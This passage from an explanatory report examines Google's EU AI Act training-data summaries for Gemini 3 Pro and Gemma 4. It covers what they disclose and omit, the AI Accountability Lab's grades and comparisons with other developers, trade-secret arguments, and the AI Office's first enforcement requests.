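The word "may" means that Google doesn't commit to having filtered out any particular kind of material. In the November 2025 model card, Google DeepMind had written that the process "involves, on a case-by-case basis" the same filtering. That wording is also vague, but it means that some filtering took place. Google gives no reason for the change.

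Google does not mention terrorist content by name, although "violent" might cover some of it. It also omits unauthorised uses of copyrighted works, which the Template also lists. This part lacks detail partly because the Template requires only a general description, but Google could have named the types of filter it used without revealing how they work.

### What is new since the model card, and what changes for Gemma 4

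Compared with the model card, the Summary adds the text size band, the private third-party datasets and their subjects, Gemini Apps as a source of chats, Gemini 3 as a source of synthetic data, and the explanation of Google-Extended. Much of the rest repeats the card. Google copied the card's description of pre-training and post-training data almost word for word, but left out a sentence about reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. In that sentence, Google stated that the techniques it used can draw on data for multi-step reasoning, problem-solving and theorem-proving.

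The written answers in Google's Summary for Gemma 4 are the same as those for Gemini 3 Pro, including the doubled "to", except for the dates, the model names and the format of the knowledge cut-off ("January 2025" instead of "01/2025"). Identical answers could be accurate if Google trained both families on similar data, since the form is general enough for the same answers to fit both.

But two of the repeated answers mean something different for Gemma. The statement about synthetic data from Gemini 3 makes more sense for Gemma 4, because Google released Gemma 4 more than four months after Gemini 3 Pro became available. It means that Google trained its open-weight models partly on the output of its commercial ones.

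In the Gemma 4 Summary, Google still describes the Google-Extended control as covering the training of "Gemini models". Google does not say whether a publisher that uses it also keeps its pages out of Gemma.

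## How useful are the summaries, and how has the regulator responded?

A regional newspaper in Ireland, for example, could learn from the Gemini 3 Pro Summary how to opt out of having Google use its articles in future, but not whether Google trained Gemini 3 Pro on them.

| The newspaper's question | What it learns from Google's Summary | What it would learn from a complete form |
|---|---|---|
| Did Google crawl news sites? | Nothing: Google names four sectors, and news isn't one of them | The kinds of site Google crawled |
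| Did Google crawl this site? | Nothing | Whether the site is in the top 10% of domains |
| Did the articles reach Google through a public dataset? | Nothing | The names of the large datasets |
| When did Google collect pages? | A knowledge cut-off of January 2025 | The first and last month |
| Does Google crawl behind paywalls? | Nothing | How the crawlers handle paywalls |
| How can the newspaper opt out? | Through robots.txt and Google-Extended | The same |
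| Whom can it ask? | A postal address in Dublin | Contact details |

The newspaper's server logs would show visits from Googlebot. But Googlebot also collects pages for Google Search, so a visit doesn't prove that Google used the page for training.

The missing start date matters if the newspaper has already opted out. If it blocked Google-Extended in 2024, for example, it couldn't find out from the Summary whether Google had collected its articles before then, or whether Google left them out of later training.

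Naming the public datasets would also help. The AI Accountability Lab points out that Common Crawl publishes separate versions by collection date, so anyone who knows which version a provider used can examine the pages in it.

The newspaper could also ask Google directly. The Commission recommends that providers tell rightsholders on request whether they scraped a particular domain, but Google doesn't offer to do this in the Summary, which gives no email address or copyright contact, only the street address of Google Ireland.

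Even a complete form might not show whether a regional newspaper's articles were used, because the newspaper could easily fall outside the top 10% of domains. The newspaper needs a way to submit a document and get a yes or no on whether it is in the training data, which *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls "membership access". The paper distinguishes this from documentation, which describes a dataset without giving outsiders access to any of it. The Template requires only documentation. Even with membership access, if a hundred sites carry the same news agency story, a yes doesn't show whose copy the developer used.

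### How AIAL grades a Summary

The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) has scored gaps like these. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) presents the approach, and the lab's *Methodology* lists the 242 metrics, each a question about the document or one of its fields.

An evaluator scores each answer 1, 0.5 or 0 and multiplies the score by a weight from 1 to 25, which reflects how important AIAL thinks the question is. For example, the question of whether the provider lists its most relevant domains has a weight of 25, while the question about the document's date format has a weight of 1. Questions that don't apply to a model don't count toward the total.

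Each metric belongs to one of six quality dimensions. Clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness make up the transparency score, while accessibility and comprehension make up the usefulness score. AIAL converts both scores to percentages and then to grades. A score of 60% is a C+ ("adequate"), and 50% is a C ("marginal").

### Google's scores

In December 2026, the Gemini 3 Pro Summary had a C+ for transparency and a C for usefulness. The table combines the section scores from the AI Accountability Lab's *Overview of Quality Assessment Findings* with the lab's August evaluation of Gemma 4. All figures are percentages.

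| Part of the Summary | Gemini 3 Pro, December: transparency | Gemini 3 Pro, December: usefulness | Gemma 4, August: transparency | Gemma 4, August: usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 60 | 53 | 59.54 | 53.6 |
| General information | 72 | 54 | 72.54 | 54.55 |
| Public datasets | 6 | 0 | 6.92 | 0 |
| Private datasets | 67 | 100 | 67.35 | 100 |
| Crawled data | 61 | 39 | 59.53 | 39.76 |
| User data | 45 | 50 | 45.45 | 50 |
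| Synthetic and other data | 78 | 58 | 78.18 | 58.62 |
| Data processing | 90 | 67 | 90 | 67.86 |
| The document itself | 85 | 65 | 88.89 | 65.79 |

Google did worst on public datasets, where the AI Accountability Lab took off points mainly because Google gave a general description instead of the list the Template requires.

Gemma 4's low usefulness score for crawled data, 39.76%, comes entirely from the missing domain list. Of the 83 applicable points in that section, Gemma 4 earned all 33 for readable and relevant descriptions but none of the 50 for a domain list that people can open and read.

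The private-data section's 100% score for usefulness overstates how useful the section is, because the score depends only on whether a non-expert could understand the description of the datasets. Google's description is one sentence naming three subject areas. It is easy to understand, but a rightsholder can learn very little from it.

By December, AIAL had raised Gemma 4's transparency score to 61%, which moved its grade from C to C+. Only the score for the crawled data section rose, to 64%. Gemini 3 Pro has 61% for that section, although Google answered the crawling questions the same way in both documents. The difference probably reflects the evaluators' judgement, so a grade that depends on one or two points doesn't mean much.

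### Comparison with other developers

| Summary | Developer | Overall transparency | Overall usefulness | Public datasets: transparency | Public datasets: usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baguettotron and Monad | Pleias | 97 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 90 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Nova 2 Lite | Amazon | 71 | 62 | 51 | 44 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 66 | 47 | 46 | 7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 60 | 53 | 6 | 0 |
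| Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 58 | 49 | 41 | 44 |

Google's Summaries score close to OpenAI's and Anthropic's overall and slightly higher on usefulness, but far lower in the section on public datasets. Of the 64 Summaries that the AI Accountability Lab had graded, only the one for Microsoft's Phi-4 had a lower transparency score in that section. In August, the lab found that most providers at least mentioned well-known datasets such as Common Crawl, though without giving the version.

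Pleias, a French start-up, and the Swiss AI Initiative show that a developer can complete the form almost perfectly, though they also have less to explain. For instance, AIAL marks the usefulness of their user-data sections as not applicable, presumably because they didn't train on any user data. Amazon is a fairer comparison for Google. It has the same scores for user data but much better ones for public datasets.

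Some developers may also have begun to list the domains they crawl. In August, the AI Accountability Lab wrote that no provider had done so. In December, it gave four Summaries, including Adobe's and Nvidia's, full marks for the usefulness of crawled data. Under its method, a provider required to publish a domain list can't get full marks without one.

### What the scores leave out

No outsider has checked Google's answers against the training data, and AIAL doesn't attempt to. Its evaluators assume an answer is correct unless something else in the document contradicts it, so a provider can earn a fair number of points with statements that nobody can test. In August, Gemma 4 scored 81.4% for correctness and 100% for consistency, but only about 52% each for clarity and completeness.

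Outsiders would find it very hard to test the summaries. Shen and colleagues explain that a model can memorise a text without ever reproducing it, so an article may have been in the training data even if testers can't extract it. Finding undisclosed sources is harder still, because testers have to guess which texts to look for. Prompting the model also can't reveal whether Google obtained people's consent or followed a site's robots.txt file. Shen and colleagues suggest that regulators may have to rely on complaints from people who know the facts, such as data workers and vendors.

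The usefulness score is also AIAL's own judgement, not the result of a trial with publishers or other readers. Blankvoort and colleagues recommend that the AI Office test the Template's fields with the people they are meant for, perhaps in a workshop. AIAL thinks low-quality Summaries may breach the AI Act, but a poor grade has no legal force.

Before the Summary appeared, Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* gave Google a score of 0 for disclosing how it acquires data. Google had answered that it used "most of these industry methods". The Summary improves on that answer because it addresses each type of source separately.

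### Is the Template too weak?

The think tank Open Future had proposed its own blueprint for the form before the Commission published the Template. In *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough*, Open Future welcomes the Commission's use of its categories of data source and its view that disclosure should cover every stage of development. But it complains that the Commission reduced the detail, above all by accepting broad ranges instead of precise figures for the size and composition of the data.

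Precise figures would make the Summaries more informative about how Google built Gemini, but they would do little for the Irish newspaper, which needs to know about one site. Google's Summary falls short mainly where the Template is already specific, so a stricter Template would achieve little unless the AI Office enforced it.

The objection to more detail is that it would expose trade secrets. Google made this argument in general terms when it signed the Code of Practice in July 2025, but it doesn't mention trade secrets in the Summary or give any other reason for leaving out the domain list.

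If developers all train on much the same public data, as Open Future suspects, naming well-known sites and datasets would reveal nothing valuable. The proportions of each source could still be secret, but the Template doesn't require developers to disclose them. The Commission already allowed for trade secrets by requiring only a partial list of domains, so a general appeal to confidentiality is a poor reason to provide no list at all.

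Warso and Keller think even near-identical domain lists would be worth publishing. Proof that every major model draws on the same public material might persuade policymakers to spend less effort on copyright disputes and more on sharing the proceeds with those who maintain that material.

A US court has considered the trade-secret argument under a similar law. California has required developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data since January 2026. Elon Musk's AI company xAI challenged the law, arguing that it forced the company to reveal trade secrets and violated its right to free speech. According to *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026), a federal court rejected the challenge in March, and xAI is appealing. The case concerns the US Constitution and doesn't bind anyone in Europe. xAI has filled in the Commission's form for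 at least two models in Europe.

Orr suggests that copyright lawsuits give developers another reason to be vague about their data. A list of domains would be useful evidence for a publisher that wanted to sue, so a company might withhold it even if competitors could learn nothing from it. There is no direct evidence that this was Google's reason.

### Would fuller disclosure bring accountability?

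Shen and colleagues doubt that disclosure rules of this kind will achieve their aims, and compare them to nutrition labels. They describe three gaps. Lawmakers often require information that doesn't match their purpose, regulators struggle to verify what companies disclose, and even accurate disclosures may not change how companies behave or what the public understands.

The newspaper's difficulties illustrate a problem with the form, which is meant to help copyright holders but doesn't cover individual works. Shen and colleagues suggest either requiring more revealing disclosures or developing technical methods that let outsiders verify claims without seeing the data. The Commission's recommendation that providers answer questions about particular domains is a step towards more revealing disclosures, but it is voluntary.

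Orr argues that even a more detailed list of contents would not be enough, because it wouldn't show why a developer chose the data or how anyone could contest the choice. For example, outsiders don't know how Google's crawlers decide which pages to collect first. Earlier research found that such decisions can favour older, well-connected, English-language sites run by institutions. Orr also objects that developers write their documentation afterwards, as a tidy account of often improvised decisions.

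Orr's argument is strongest for people concerned about bias. Someone who wants to know why Gemini handles Maltese badly, if it does, would learn more from Google's rules for selecting and filtering text than from a list of domains. But a copyright holder must first establish that Google used its work, and Google's reasons for using it matter much less.

### The AI Office's first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce the rules. The date comes from *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers. Mätzler describes the office's approach before August as very cooperative. The office now expects companies to have their documentation ready and to have either signed the Code of Practice or found another way to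 comply. It has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, the kind of source that Shen and colleagues think regulators will need.

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed in an interview two days later that some developers of the "most advanced" models had received the requests about safety and cybersecurity (Euractiv, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). Others had not, because the Commission had already been in close contact with them for months.

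The Commission also asked more than 30 AI companies to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules. Virkkunen said the Commission had contacted developers that had not published the training-data form or had not replied to informal questions about copyright. By that account, a company that had published a vague Summary was not necessarily among those contacted.

Google is not publicly known to have received either kind of request. Virkkunen named no companies, and Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Mistral did not immediately reply when Euractiv asked whether the Commission had contacted them. Google had published both of its Summaries before the requests went out, so it would not count as a company that had published none. The AI Office could still have asked Google about the models for which AIAL has found no Summary, or about copyright questions that Google had left unanswered.

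Companies must answer a formal request from the Commission. If a company doesn't, the Commission can send another request, and the company risks a fine if it ignores that too. The Commission can also evaluate models itself or order a provider to take specific measures. As of early December 2026, the AI Office had published no finding on either of Google's Summaries.

A central register would make this supervision easier. Blankvoort and colleagues propose that the AI Office host all Summaries on one portal, with an online form that guides providers through each field. They also advise against sending readers elsewhere for required information, which Google does by linking to its general list of crawlers.

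### The competition inquiry

The Commission is investigating Google's use of YouTube content, one of the Summary's omissions, under competition law rather than the AI Act. It opened the investigation in December 2025, seven months before Google published the Summary. According to SiliconANGLE's *EU will investigate Google over how it uses online content* (2025), the Commission is examining whether Google trained its generative models on YouTube content without paying creators adequately or letting them opt out. It is also examining Google's use of publishers' content in AI-generated search answers.

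The investigation doesn't show that Google trained Gemini 3 Pro on YouTube videos, but it does mean that Google already knew the Commission was interested in the subject when it left YouTube out of the Summary. Google warned that the investigation "risks stifling innovation".
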